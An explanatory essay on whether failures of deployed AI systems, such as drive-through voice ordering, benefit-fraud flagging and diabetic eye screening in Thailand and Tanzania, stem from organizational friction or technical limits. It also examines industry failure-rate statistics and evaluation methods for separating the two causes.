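# Why fielded AI systems fail: telling organizational causes from technical limits

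## What counts as a failed deployment, and the two usual explanations

Organizations use artificial intelligence (AI) to take orders, answer telephones, flag sick patients and choose where police patrol, and some of these systems fail once real work begins. People usually explain these failures in one of two ways. Some blame the organization for buying the wrong product, feeding it poor records or never training the staff. Others blame the technology, arguing that even a well-run organization could not have got good results from it. It matters which explanation is right because the remedies differ, but the same facts often fit both.

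In January 2025, testers posing as customers made 120 visits to American drive-throughs where a voice system took the orders, 40 at each of three chains. Intouch Insight's *Emerging Experiences* (2025) reports that 83% of the orders were correct, compared with 89% in the firm's 2024 survey of lanes where employees took the orders. An employee had to step in on 26 visits. The software's trouble with customized orders accounted for 65% of the mistakes, which suggests a technical cause.

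The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* reports that employees stepped in on 3% of visits at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's, and it treats the low rate at Bojangles as a sign of mature software. But Bojangles also had the lowest share of correct orders, 78%, and Taco Bell had the highest, 93%. Taco Bell crews may have caught mistakes that Bojangles crews missed, in which case staffing and workflow explain part of the difference. Wendy's doesn't fit that pattern, because its employees stepped in often and only 80% of its orders were correct. The chains differed in both software and crews, and with 40 visits per chain, a single order changes the score by 2.5 percentage points, so these figures can't show how much of the difference comes from the software and how much from the staff.

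### Three forms of failure

A failed deployment is a system in real use that its operator withdrew, that did serious harm, or that did not deliver its stated benefit. McDonald's withdrew one in 2024, when it ended a test of voice ordering with IBM that had reached more than 100 restaurants (Sataua, 2026, *Who's taking your fast-food order?*). *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) cites a harmful one, MIDAS, a Michigan program that falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

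A missing benefit is harder to see. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union, the Finance Sector Union, disputed this. Its *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes rising call volumes, overtime, and team leaders answering telephones. The bank reversed the cuts and, in a statement printed in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, blamed its own assessment of the roles. The union also accused the bank of hiding the call figures. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether the bot did less than its makers promised or the bank misjudged demand.

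Whether a system counts as failed can depend on the analyst's definition of failure. Sarosa and Zowghi, in *Recover from information system failure*, describe an Indonesian maker of stone furniture whose web catalogue was delivered on time and within budget. The owner never updated it, could not answer customers' emails, and had received no new orders for months, but he kept paying for the site because he was proud to have it on his business card. The information-systems researcher Chris Sauer considers a system failed only when its supporters give up on it and work on it stops, so the catalogue had not failed by his definition. Kalle Lyytinen and Rudy Hirschheim, who also study information systems, would classify the catalogue as a failure because they count any system that people hardly use as one.

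Whether the drive-through systems failed likewise depends on the measure used. Customers in the voice lanes took 5 minutes 17 seconds on average, 12 seconds less than in the comparison survey, and 93% were satisfied, compared with 94% in that survey. The software provided a little of the speed a chain might have bought it for, but not the accuracy.

Raji and colleagues considered several general definitions of a working system and found problems with each. Fitness for the intended use cannot be tested if that use is impossible. A product can meet its vendor's claims and still be too weak for the problem. A definition based on stakeholders' expectations would cover almost any ethical complaint. Judging a system by its stated benefit also has a weakness, because a modest promise is easy to keep, and this is one reason to count serious harm separately.

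### Causes in the organization

Institutional friction covers causes of failure in an organization's procurement, records, workflow, staffing, training, incentives and oversight. Many of these problems are older than AI. Procurement failed at another firm in Sarosa and Zowghi's study, which bought a web catalogue from a developer who visited three times, twice to negotiate the sale, and then abandoned the job. The furniture maker's problem was training, which he had received but forgotten.

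Idaho's formula for setting disabled people's allowances under Medicaid, a public health insurance program, failed because of poor records and weak oversight. According to Raji and colleagues, the state had to discard two-thirds of its historical records because of entry errors and nonsensical data before it could build the formula. The officials who reviewed appeals then said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question a result. In Indiana, the problem was incentives. With a $1.4 billion contract in place, the governor kept a welfare automation program going even though denials of applications had risen by 54%. AI order-taking at drive-throughs depends on staffing and workflow, because an employee has to be free to listen and able to take over in the middle of an order.

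*Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) states the organizational explanation strongly. The research institute RAND identified five root causes of failure from interviews with data scientists and engineers, and the paper counts only one as technical: asking AI to do what the state of the art cannot. But poor data is among the other four, and it is not obvious whether that is an organizational or a technical cause.

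### Causes in the technology

A technical limit is a cause of failure that lies in what the system can do. There are three kinds, and some are more likely to be fixable than others.

A model limit is an error that a better model, given the same inputs, would not make. Alex Susskind, who studies restaurants at Cornell University, told Sataua that he asked a pizzeria's AI phone assistant for one pizza, half pepperoni and half plain, and that it kept changing the order to two pizzas.

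An information limit is an error that no model could avoid because the inputs lack the needed facts. If a survey records only that a girl feels "not very close" to her mother, no model can determine from that answer whether the two are merely distant or have physical fights.

Unpredictability is the prediction error that remains because nothing measurable beforehand determines the outcome. For example, a boy's grades collapse in the one term he studies in a basement with video games.

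Both children appear in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023), which reports interviews with 40 families from a long-running American survey. Hundreds of other researchers had already competed to predict how children in that survey would be doing at 15, using 12,942 items of data gathered by the age of nine. For school grades, the best entry scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction. It predicted a grade average of 2.71 for the girl, who reported 1.25, and 3.15 for the boy, who reported 1.75.

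A standard piece of statistics makes the distinction more exact. Let Y be the outcome, X the recorded facts and f(X) the model's prediction. The expected squared error then splits in two:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

The variance term measures how widely outcomes differ among people with identical records. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error because no model can distinguish between these people. The other term, which they call learning error, is the squared gap between the true average outcome for each such group and the model's prediction. A better method or more training cases can shrink it, so it corresponds to a model limit. Irreducible error combines information limits and unpredictability.

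Critics of a technology often call its failures inherent. That description fits unpredictability well, because when the boy was nine, nobody could have recorded where he would do his schoolwork years later. An information limit is inherent only while the inputs stay the same, and the survey could have asked a more detailed question about the mother. A model limit is hardly inherent. The pizzeria's employees blamed a bug for Susskind's trouble, and the restaurant later fixed it.

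In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) object even to treating some error as definitively irreducible. They argue that what is irreducible depends on the information available, and that nobody can know how close a model is to the best attainable result because nobody can measure pure chance directly. They are right that the line between missing information and pure chance moves as measurement improves. But for someone deciding whether to buy a system this year, error due to a fact that no one yet knows how to collect is effectively irreducible.

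Lundberg and colleagues point out that collecting more variables without adding cases can increase learning error, so fixing an information limit may create a model limit. Sometimes changing the task is easier. Yan and Rahal note that a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now.

Organizational and technical causes are hardest to separate when a system relies on records. Raji and colleagues describe American health records as fragmented, often wrong, and shaped by the needs of billing. A model that uses these records is limited by the information in them, and institutional friction is the reason for that limit. The same error therefore has both a technical and an organizational explanation, and an analysis that reports only one is incomplete.

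### Changed conditions and trusting users

Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from those of training or testing. The usual trigger is distribution shift, a difference between the data in the field and the training data. The mix of cases may change, as when a hospital's new patients are older, or the meaning of the data may change, as when a restaurant puts an old name on a new dish. Raji and colleagues cite research on image-recognition models that had been tested against artificial distortions but still performed poorly under real changes in lighting or pose. Customers also do things that are hard to anticipate. eWeek's *Taco Bell Scales Back AI Plans as Drive-Through Tech Faces Problems* describes a video in which a man appears to crash the ordering system by asking for 18,000 cups of water.

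Brittleness is usually a limit of the model, since a more robust model would have handled the same image or sentence. An organization is still partly responsible if it deployed the model without testing it under its own conditions.

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists brittleness as a model failure and automation bias as one of the human and organizational conditions that affect whether people detect and contain such failures. Both can therefore contribute to the same accident, as when a model errs in unfamiliar conditions and the person responsible for catching the error accepts the output.

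Britain's Home Office came close to this when it pursued cheating in English language exams taken by foreign students. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for stand-ins and classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office began cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to validate the results and had not yet sought expert opinion on the voice evidence. Raji and colleagues report that experts later put the error rate anywhere from 1% to 30%. But the Home Office was keen to find cheats, and it is hard to tell automation bias from eagerness for a result.

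### The arithmetic of alarms

Many systems only raise an alarm, and four quantities describe how well they do it. Sensitivity is the share of ill people who trigger the alarm, and specificity is the share of well people who don't. The base rate is the share of people who are ill. Positive predictive value, the one a nurse notices, is the share of alarms that are correct.

If 2% of 1,000 patients are ill, a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will sound the alarm for 18 of the 20 ill patients. It will also sound 98 false alarms, for a tenth of the 980 patients who are well.

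| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 18 divided by 116, or about 16%, which means more than five false alarms for every true one. On a ward where 20% of patients are ill, the same system, with no change to its software, would give 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 69%. Overall accuracy hides the problem because the system classifies 90% of the patients in the table correctly, but a system that never sounded an alarm would classify 98% of them correctly.

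Suppose the nurses on the first ward stop responding to alarms, and a patient dies after a correct one. An inquiry could fault the nurses' training and supervision. It could just as easily fault the model for not distinguishing ill patients from well ones accurately enough for such a rare condition. For even half of the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to exceed 98%. The hospital also chose the ward, and hospitals often set the alarm threshold.

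### Why the diagnosis matters

If friction caused the failure, the organization needs repair, because a better model would still be given bad records and its alarms would still go unanswered. If the model was the limit, it makes sense to wait for a better one or buy one. When the limit is missing information, the remedy is to collect it. If nobody can, or if the outcome is unpredictable, it makes sense to drop the task or set a more modest one. A hospital that mistakes the cause may drill its nurses to answer alarms that are mostly false, which wastes their time, or wait for a better model while its records stay wrong, which won't fix the problem.

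Forecasts of adoption also depend on which explanation is right. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that people use slow adoption as an excuse for missing capabilities. Companies hire people all the time, he says, and an AI that could learn on the job as people do would be easier to take on than a new employee because it could read a firm's files in minutes. If he is right, disappointing deployments reflect what models cannot yet do, and use will spread very fast once they can. The essay *AI as Normal Technology*, as summarized in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, argues instead that adoption depends on changes to processes, organizations, laws and norms, and that the effects of AI unfold over decades. On that view, even a very capable model would face many of the obstacles that slowed earlier models.

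Drive-through voice ordering has progressed since 2025, and supporters of either explanation could cite that progress as evidence. McDonald's is testing a new voice system that it says is accurate more than 90% of the time. Taco Bell had voice ordering in more than 890 restaurants by July 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*). *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that orders needing help from the crew at the two chains have fallen by half since January.

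In Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), order accuracy at the voice-AI locations rose to 90.8%, slightly above the 89.3% for the main survey. Burger King had replaced Bojangles, the lowest scorer of January 2025, so part of the rise may come from the change of chains. The rest looks like an improvement in the model, but the restaurants had also had another year to adjust their menus, train their crews and learn when to step in. Separating these two explanations would require a comparison that changes either the software or the restaurant while holding the other fixed.

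## What surveys and incident collections say about causes

One case, such as the drive-throughs, rarely shows whether the software or the organization was at fault, so people look at large numbers of cases. Many cite RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry, 2024), which is based on interviews with 65 people who had built AI models, 50 in industry and 15 in universities. The industry interviews produced five causes: leaders who misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem, unsuitable data, engineers who chased new technology for its own sake, too little investment in infrastructure, and tasks beyond what AI could yet do.

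According to *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase*, 84% of the industry interviewees (42 people) named leadership as the primary cause of failure. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out that most interviewees were engineers without management roles, which may have biased the results towards blaming leaders. However, they also admitted some faults of their own profession, such as a preference for the newest tools.

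The 84% is also a share of people, not of projects. Suppose every engineer had seen ten projects fail, six of them because of leaders. They would all name leadership as the main cause, even though four in ten failures had a different cause. *Why 84% of AI projects fail* (Vyborov, 2025) mistakenly attributes 84% of failures to leadership, and *Why AI Readiness* makes the same mistake after first reporting the figure correctly.

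### Where "more than 80 percent" comes from

RAND is better known for the claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other corporate IT projects, but it did not measure that figure. Its report introduces the claim with "by some estimates", according to *AI Apocalypse*, a blog post that quotes the report at length. *Keep Your AI Projects on Track* (Bojinov, 2023) made nearly the same comparison a year earlier and also cited only "some estimates".

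A likely origin is Kahn's *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?* (2022), which mentions unnamed recent surveys of business leaders with failure rates between 83% and 92%. The article is a profile of Arijit Sengupta, whose company, Aible, sells AI software that lets businesses rely less on data scientists. Sengupta blames data scientists for caring more about a model's accuracy than about profit. His evidence includes a contest in which, he says, high school students using Aible's software always beat university data science students. The data scientists RAND interviewed blame managers instead.

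Another often-repeated figure, an 85% failure rate for AI projects, probably began as a misreading. In 2018 the research firm Gartner predicted that 85% of AI projects through 2022 would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* suggests that later writers restated this as a failure rate. Gartner's figure was a forecast, and a system that produces some errors can still be useful.

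None of these sources counts projects using a stated definition of failure, so the 80% figure is too weak to support any conclusion about causes. It also describes different cases from those in the news, since UQ Business School's *Question the hype* applies it to projects that fail out of public view rather than to publicized disasters such as the fatal Uber crash. Many of those projects were never put to real use, so they are not failed deployments.

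### Is only one of the five causes technical?

*Why AI Readiness* classifies only one of the five causes as technical, but examples from RAND's interviews make that count look less certain.

| RAND's cause | Example | Organizational reading | Technical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Managers ask for a pricing model without explaining that they want the best margin, not the most sales | Nobody explained the goal | None |
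| Data | An online shop logs clicks but not the other items on the screen | The shop kept poor records | The inputs lack needed facts |
| Chasing technology | A team applies machine learning where a few if-then rules would do | Poor choice of tool | None |
| Infrastructure | The live computer systems are incompatible with the model | Too little investment | The model's requirements are too demanding |
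| Immature technology | Even the most advanced model cannot do the task | Leaders chose the wrong task | The model is not good enough |

ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* quotes RAND's example of an online shop, which is the hardest case to classify. Nobody can now recover what the shop's customers saw last year, so a model trained on the old log can't learn which items they passed over. The missing data is an information limit for that model, but it is also institutional friction, because the shop could have recorded what customers saw and can start tomorrow. Better record-keeping can't fix some other data problems. If the event of interest is rare, a company may have millions of records and only a handful of useful examples.

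Inflated expectations are just as ambiguous. Gradient Flow lists them under leadership, and ITPro discusses them under the limits of AI. Both placements are reasonable, because an expectation is inflated only in relation to what the model can do, and a better model could meet it without any change in the leaders. *Prioritize Human Factors*, from the human resources association SHRM, goes furthest from a technical explanation, finding human factors in all five causes. The number of technical causes therefore depends a good deal on who classifies them, and counting categories would not show how often each occurs.

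Some individual cases do strongly support the organizational explanation. *Why AI Readiness* describes a General Motors seat bracket, designed with AI, that was 40% lighter and 20% stronger than the original. It never went into production because the company's supply chain was built for stamped steel. Even here, a tool that took the supply chain into account might have proposed a bracket the company could make.

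### The 95 percent figure

In August 2025, a new figure replaced RAND's in the headlines. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, describes a sharp fall in technology shares that week. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, by Challapally, Pease, Raskar and Chari of NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project on AI agents. According to *The $40 Billion Infrastructure Gap*, they interviewed people at 52 organizations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 public AI initiatives.

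Of the organizations studied, 60% had evaluated AI tools built for a specific business task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into production, which leaves the 95%. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) objects that this figure includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, a quarter succeeded in putting a tool into production.

The definition of success also varies between accounts. In the passage that the software engineer Sean Goedecke quotes, a tool succeeded if users or executives had remarked on its "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, a demanding test that depends on opinion. The summary quoted in University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace* counts pilots rather than tools, and describes the successful 5% as "extracting millions in value". Harvard's Belfer Center (2026) gives a third version, in which 95% of the companies that invested in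 generative AI got no return.

Wiblin believes the 5% comes from the 52 interviews alone, which would mean that two or three organizations succeeded. If three succeeded and the 52 were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 1% to 16%. His preferred figure, the success rate among organizations with pilots, is even less certain because only about a fifth of the 52, or ten organizations, had pilots. Three successes out of ten are compatible with any true rate from about 7% to 65%. The real uncertainty is larger because conference audiences and willing interviewees are not a random sample.

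The report contains evidence for both organizational and technical causes. It said the divide seemed to come from "approach" rather than model quality, which Kahn took as a verdict on how companies had used the technology. Wiblin notes that survey respondents most often attributed stalled pilots to unwillingness to adopt new tools. But he also says one of the report's main conclusions was that the tools lacked learning, memory and the ability to adapt to context, which are technical limits.

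The survey proposed agent frameworks, including NANDA itself, as the remedy. All four authors worked on such technology, and Wiblin found no disclosure of a conflict of interest. They may be right, but a survey like this can't establish that. The pilots also ran on models from about 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what models can do now.

Goedecke compares the 95% with an 81% failure rate for ordinary corporate IT projects, drawn from the CHAOS survey of software projects. RAND cites a claim that AI projects fail twice as often as ordinary ones, which is impossible if ordinary projects fail 81% of the time. The two comparisons must use different definitions of failure, different projects, or both.

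### Surveys from 2026

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between May 4 and June 8, 2026. Patangay's *State of AI Report 2026* reports that 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, while 37% said it had added anything to their organization's operating earnings, down from 39% a year earlier. The 6% whom McKinsey calls high performers had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI.

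This survey compares successful users with the rest, which RAND's interviews did not. But it can't show that redesign caused the success, because a company whose AI works well has more reason to reorganize around it. McKinsey also sells advice on reorganizing, and Patangay's article appeared on the site of a company that sells AI services.

A company that reports no measurable benefit from AI may have gained nothing, or it may have been unable to calculate the gain. In *From GenAI Ambition to Enterprise Value*, the consulting firm BCG, which sells similar advice, reports that only 45% of the finance executives it surveyed could quantify their return on AI. The median reported return was about 10%, which BCG says is half of what many companies aim for.

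A March 2026 article by two members of Harvard Business School's AI institute and Jared Spataro, who heads marketing for Microsoft's workplace AI, blames the organization more directly. The three writers conclude that the main obstacle is "rarely model quality or data availability", as quoted in the institute's *Why Your AI Strategy May Be Failing*. Their example is a professional-services firm in more than 170 countries that had dozens of regional versions of the "same" process, which would make any software hard to install. But the article draws on leaders from a dozen organizations and concerns companies trying to extend successful pilots, so projects that failed because the model was too weak would have dropped out earlier. Microsoft also has an interest in customers believing that the technology they already own is good enough.

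### A collection selected for faulty technology

Raji and colleagues, by contrast, selected only cases in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm. They started with a public repository of more than 800 incidents and controversies, which journalism professionals had helped compile, and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021. The technology in each case also had to be described as AI, machine learning or data-driven. They excluded what they call "meta" failures, in which the surrounding infrastructure or environment caused harm through the system.

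They then sorted the cases into four groups:

- **Impossible tasks.** Some have no plausible link between input and answer, such as inferring from a face whether someone is a criminal. Others are impossible in practice because the necessary data do not exist or are inaccessible.
- **Engineering failures.** The developers designed or built the system badly, or left out a safety feature. Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector in 2014 because a feature for silencing it with a wave of the hand could switch it off by accident.
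- **Failures after deployment.** The system meets conditions, attacks or uses that its makers did not plan for. Google's search engine, asked what to do during a seizure, once returned a list of things not to do.
- **Communication failures.** Someone misstates what the product can do. The start-up ScaleFactor advertised AI that would replace accountants, while dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand.

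The first group matters most for the technical explanation, because no amount of training or better management would make those tasks possible with the same inputs. The examples of practical impossibility are less clear-cut, and organizational causes appear in the collection even though it was designed to leave them out. Raji and colleagues say that policy, data or social choices can make a task impossible for one set of developers and possible for another, and they give the fragmented records of American healthcare as an example. They also class Idaho's Medicaid formula as an engineering failure because its builders chose to use bad data, although that data came from the state's own record-keeping.

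The selection suited the paper's purpose, which was to show that many AI products do not work, at a time when much policy writing assumed that they did. The sample cannot show how often the technology is to blame, because it includes only cases in which the technology was blamed. Dividing 283 by 800 does not give that share either, because the paper also excluded cases whose technology was not described as AI.

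### What a less biased sample would need

In all of these studies, the causes identified depend largely on how the respondents or cases were selected. Engineers blame bad management, studies of companies whose pilots succeeded find bad workflows, and a collection of faulty products shows product faults. Answers also vary with the respondent's rank. In a survey of major corporate initiatives, not limited to AI, the consultancy Insigniam (2026) found that 52% of vice presidents and senior vice presidents thought execution had drifted from the original intent, compared with 17% of top executives at the same companies.

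A fairer study would start from a complete list of the systems that a group of organizations put to work in a given period and draw cases from it at random. The successes have to stay in. If 84% of failed projects had confused leaders, and 84% of successful ones did too, confused leaders would explain nothing. The researchers would also need to fix the definition of failure before they knew the outcomes, and to question managers, engineers, users and vendors about the same system. At least two people with nothing to sell should then code the causes separately, with permission to assign more than one to a case. (Formal accident investigations meet some of these conditions, but only for accidents.)

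Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* describes how Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues embedded themselves with software developers at a multinational fashion company from October 2019 to December 2023. They watched projects unfold, so they did not have to rely on what people remembered after a failure. But a study of one company cannot show how common a cause is elsewhere. The Belfer Center study, which sought only a qualitative picture, drew its executives from a professional network and acknowledges that they may not be representative.

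Even with better sampling, interviews and observation would record which model a company used and what went wrong, but not what would have happened with a different model in the same company.

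## Tests that separate the model from the organization

Program evaluators, who study whether social programs work, faced this problem long before AI. When a program brings no benefit, they ask whether the idea behind it was carried out and did not work (theory failure) or was never properly carried out (implementation failure). The sociologist Edward Suchman drew this distinction in 1967.

The textbook *Purposeful Program Theory*, by Sue Funnell and Patricia Rogers, illustrates the difference with apples. Suppose a health program gives apples to one group of people and not to another, and the two groups end up equally healthy. Perhaps apples don't improve health. But perhaps people never ate them, or the apples were too small, too few or unripe, in which case the result doesn't show whether apples improve health. The measure of health may also have been too crude to detect a benefit. An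 evaluator who measured only health can't tell which of these happened.

Carol Weiss, an evaluation researcher, wanted evaluators to set out the steps by which a program should produce its benefit and then check each one. She applied this method, theory-based evaluation, to community programs for children and families in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*. In Global Family Research Project's *Where We've Been and Where We're Going*, she explains that evaluators who follow the steps can tell which ones lead to good results and which are "wishful fancies". Weiss also separated a program's planned activities from the mechanism that should turn them into results. As *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* points out, staff can carry out a program correctly and get good results for a reason its designers did not expect.

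AI eye screening has steps of this kind. A nurse photographs the retina, the software judges the photograph, the patient hears the result, and anyone who needs treatment goes to a specialist. Checking each step shows where the process broke down, but not always why. An unusable photograph may come from a badly lit room or from software that is too strict about quality. Theory failure also differs from a technical limit. If the plan assumed that a nurse with a long queue could take perfect photographs, the theory was wrong about the clinic, however good the model was. A predictive policing trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no measurable effect on crime, and its evaluators had to consider both kinds of failure.

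### Changing one thing at a time

A substitution test changes the model while the organization stays the same, or the reverse, and checks whether the failure goes away. If a hospital replaces its model and the missed cases stop, the old model was at least part of the cause. Both versions have to handle comparable cases over the same period, and assigning cases or sites at random is the best way to make them comparable. Evaluators also have to measure the outcome the same way for both versions and record anything else that changed.

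Replaying stored cases through another model costs much less than testing that model in the field. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022) cites a study that directly compared seven automated eye-screening systems. A replay can show that another model would have given a better answer, but not that the staff would have acted on it. The stored cases may also depend on the old model, for example if nurses retook the photographs it rejected. To test the organization's role, researchers can keep the model and change the support around it, as a study of Kenyan clinics did with a language model.

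It is often hard to change only one thing in a test. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) describes a randomized trial of screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. The trial included 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania. The news agency Xinhua reports in *AI辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗* (2026) that among people who needed a referral, 35.9% of those screened with AI went to an eye clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of those screened in the usual way.

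The trial's researchers think part of the difference may come from timing. The software gave its result at once, so staff could advise the patient face to face. In the usual process a person graded the images, and patients often heard by telephone weeks later. The trial therefore changed both the grader and the workflow. A third group, whose images a person graded immediately, would show how much of the gain came from speed alone. Evidence on such questions is scarce. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy in LMICs* summarizes a review that found mostly studies of accuracy, and only three on whether clinics could put the tools to use.

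Comparing one model across several sites doesn't require replacing anything. If the model does well at some sites and badly at others, it cannot be the whole explanation, and the analyst can look for what differs between the sites. If it does badly everywhere, the model is the most likely cause, unless the sites share a fault such as poor instructions from the vendor. The comparison requires the same version and settings at each site, and either similar patients or records good enough to adjust for the differences. Otherwise a well-run clinic can look bad because the model does poorly on patients who differ from those in its training data.

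Keeping the settings the same across sites can conflict with safety. Google tested a breast-screening model at 12 London sites without letting it affect patients' care. According to Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, the researchers monitored how many women the system would have recalled for further tests and adjusted its threshold to suit local conditions. This is sensible, but an analyst comparing sites with different settings is no longer comparing quite the same system.

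When an organization upgrades its AI system, an analyst can compare its results before and after the change. The analyst needs the exact date of the upgrade, several measurements from before and after it, and ideally a similar site that kept the old version. The drive-through surveys, with one accuracy score a year, lacked most of this. Vendors may also retrain staff when they install a new version, so the training could account for any improvement.

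Even when nobody can change the model or the organization, an analyst can do a ceiling calculation. It estimates the best result that a faultless organization could get from the existing model, or that the existing organization could get from a faultless model. The calculation requires a success rate for each step between the model's output and the final result.

The Tanzanian trial can serve as an example if we make up one missing figure. Suppose the software caught 90% of the people who needed a referral, and nobody else went to the eye clinic. If the model had caught everyone and the same share of them had attended, attendance would have risen from 35.9% to about 40%. It would have risen to 90% if everyone the actual software caught had attended. On these assumptions, most of the loss occurs after the software identifies who needs a referral. The hospitals are not necessarily responsible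 for all of that loss, since some patients may not have been able to afford the journey.

Ceilings are most useful for ruling out explanations. If a vendor promised to get 95% of these patients to a specialist, but the software misses a tenth of them, no improvement in the hospitals could have met that target.

### Dividing the credit between two causes

Each test fills in part of a four-cell table. In this invented example, a system currently succeeds in 20% of cases.

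| | Actual organization | Better organization |
|---|---|---|
| Actual model | 20% | 60% |
| Better model | 30% | 90% |

Improving both the model and the organization adds 70 percentage points, but how much each contributes depends on which improves first. If the model improves first, it adds 10 points and the better organization then adds 60. If the organization improves first, it adds 40 points and the better model then adds 30.

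The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the gains of a joint effort, averages over both orders:

Model: ½ × [(30 − 20) + (90 − 60)] = 20 points

Organization: ½ × [(60 − 20) + (90 − 30)] = 50 points

These shares add up to the full 70 points, but the split between them depends partly on a convention. Made separately, the two changes add only 10 and 40 points. The remaining 20 appear only when both changes are in place, which statisticians call an interaction. The Shapley value gives half of this surplus to each cause because its rules treat the two alike. That is reasonable, but the four success rates do not require it. Other ways of dividing the surplus could put the model's share anywhere from 10 to 30 points, or 14% to 43% of the gain.

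A simple process would produce these figures. Suppose the model gives the right answer in 60% of cases and the staff act on a third of its right answers, so 20% of cases succeed. A better model is right in 90% of cases, and a better organization acts on every right answer. Multiplying the model's rate by the organization's gives the success rate in each of the four cells. The better model adds 10 percentage points in the original organization and 30 in the better one, because staff there act on more of its right answers.

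The interaction appears when the analyst measures effects in percentage points but disappears in ratios. The better model multiplies the success rate by 1.5 in either organization, and the better organization triples it with either model. Percentage points are usually the natural choice for a hospital because they correspond to numbers of patients.

A substitution test can also mislead when the effects of the model and the organization interact. Suppose that replacing the model alone leaves the success rate at 20%, as does reorganizing the staff alone, but doing both raises it to 90%. Defenders of the model and defenders of the organization could each cite a failed test as proof that the fault lay elsewhere. If instead either change alone raised the rate to 90%, each test on its own would appear to identify the sole cause.

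A manager can often decide what to do without dividing the credit between the model and the organization. In the original example, a manager with money for only one change should improve the organization, because that gains 40 points and upgrading the model gains 10. After that change, the model upgrade would add 30 points, so it might be worth buying later even if it looked like a poor purchase at the start.

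### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy is a well-documented case for these tests. By 2016 the company had a model that performed on par with eye doctors, according to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the model was more than 90% accurate in the lab and could in principle return a result in less than ten minutes. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks.

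Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the deep learning system described in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The developers had trained the software on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a certain standard. The nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The software ran on remote computers, so slow internet connections held up the queue. One nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

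The software's main benefit was an immediate result, and patients whose images it rejected did not get one. It is harder to say whether the model or the organization was at fault, because changing either one might fix each of the problems.

| Problem | Technical remedy | Organizational remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected images | A model that tolerates dim or blurred photographs | Better lighting and trained photographers |
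| Slow uploads | Software that runs on a computer in the clinic | A faster connection |
| Unnecessary trips to a specialist | A less strict quality threshold | Remote review of rejected images |

A second study makes it unlikely that the software was bad at recognizing disease. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. Regional retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure, and other specialists determined the correct answers. The software detected 91.4% of the patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists. Its specificity was 95.4%, compared with 95.5% for the regional specialists, and 79% of its alarms were correct.

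This comparison is close to a substitution test, because human specialists and the model graded the same photographs. The specialists did no better overall and missed more disease, so replacing the software with them would not have made the grading more accurate. However, the study left out patients whose eyes nobody could photograph, and its grading figures do not show who was responsible for the rejected images.

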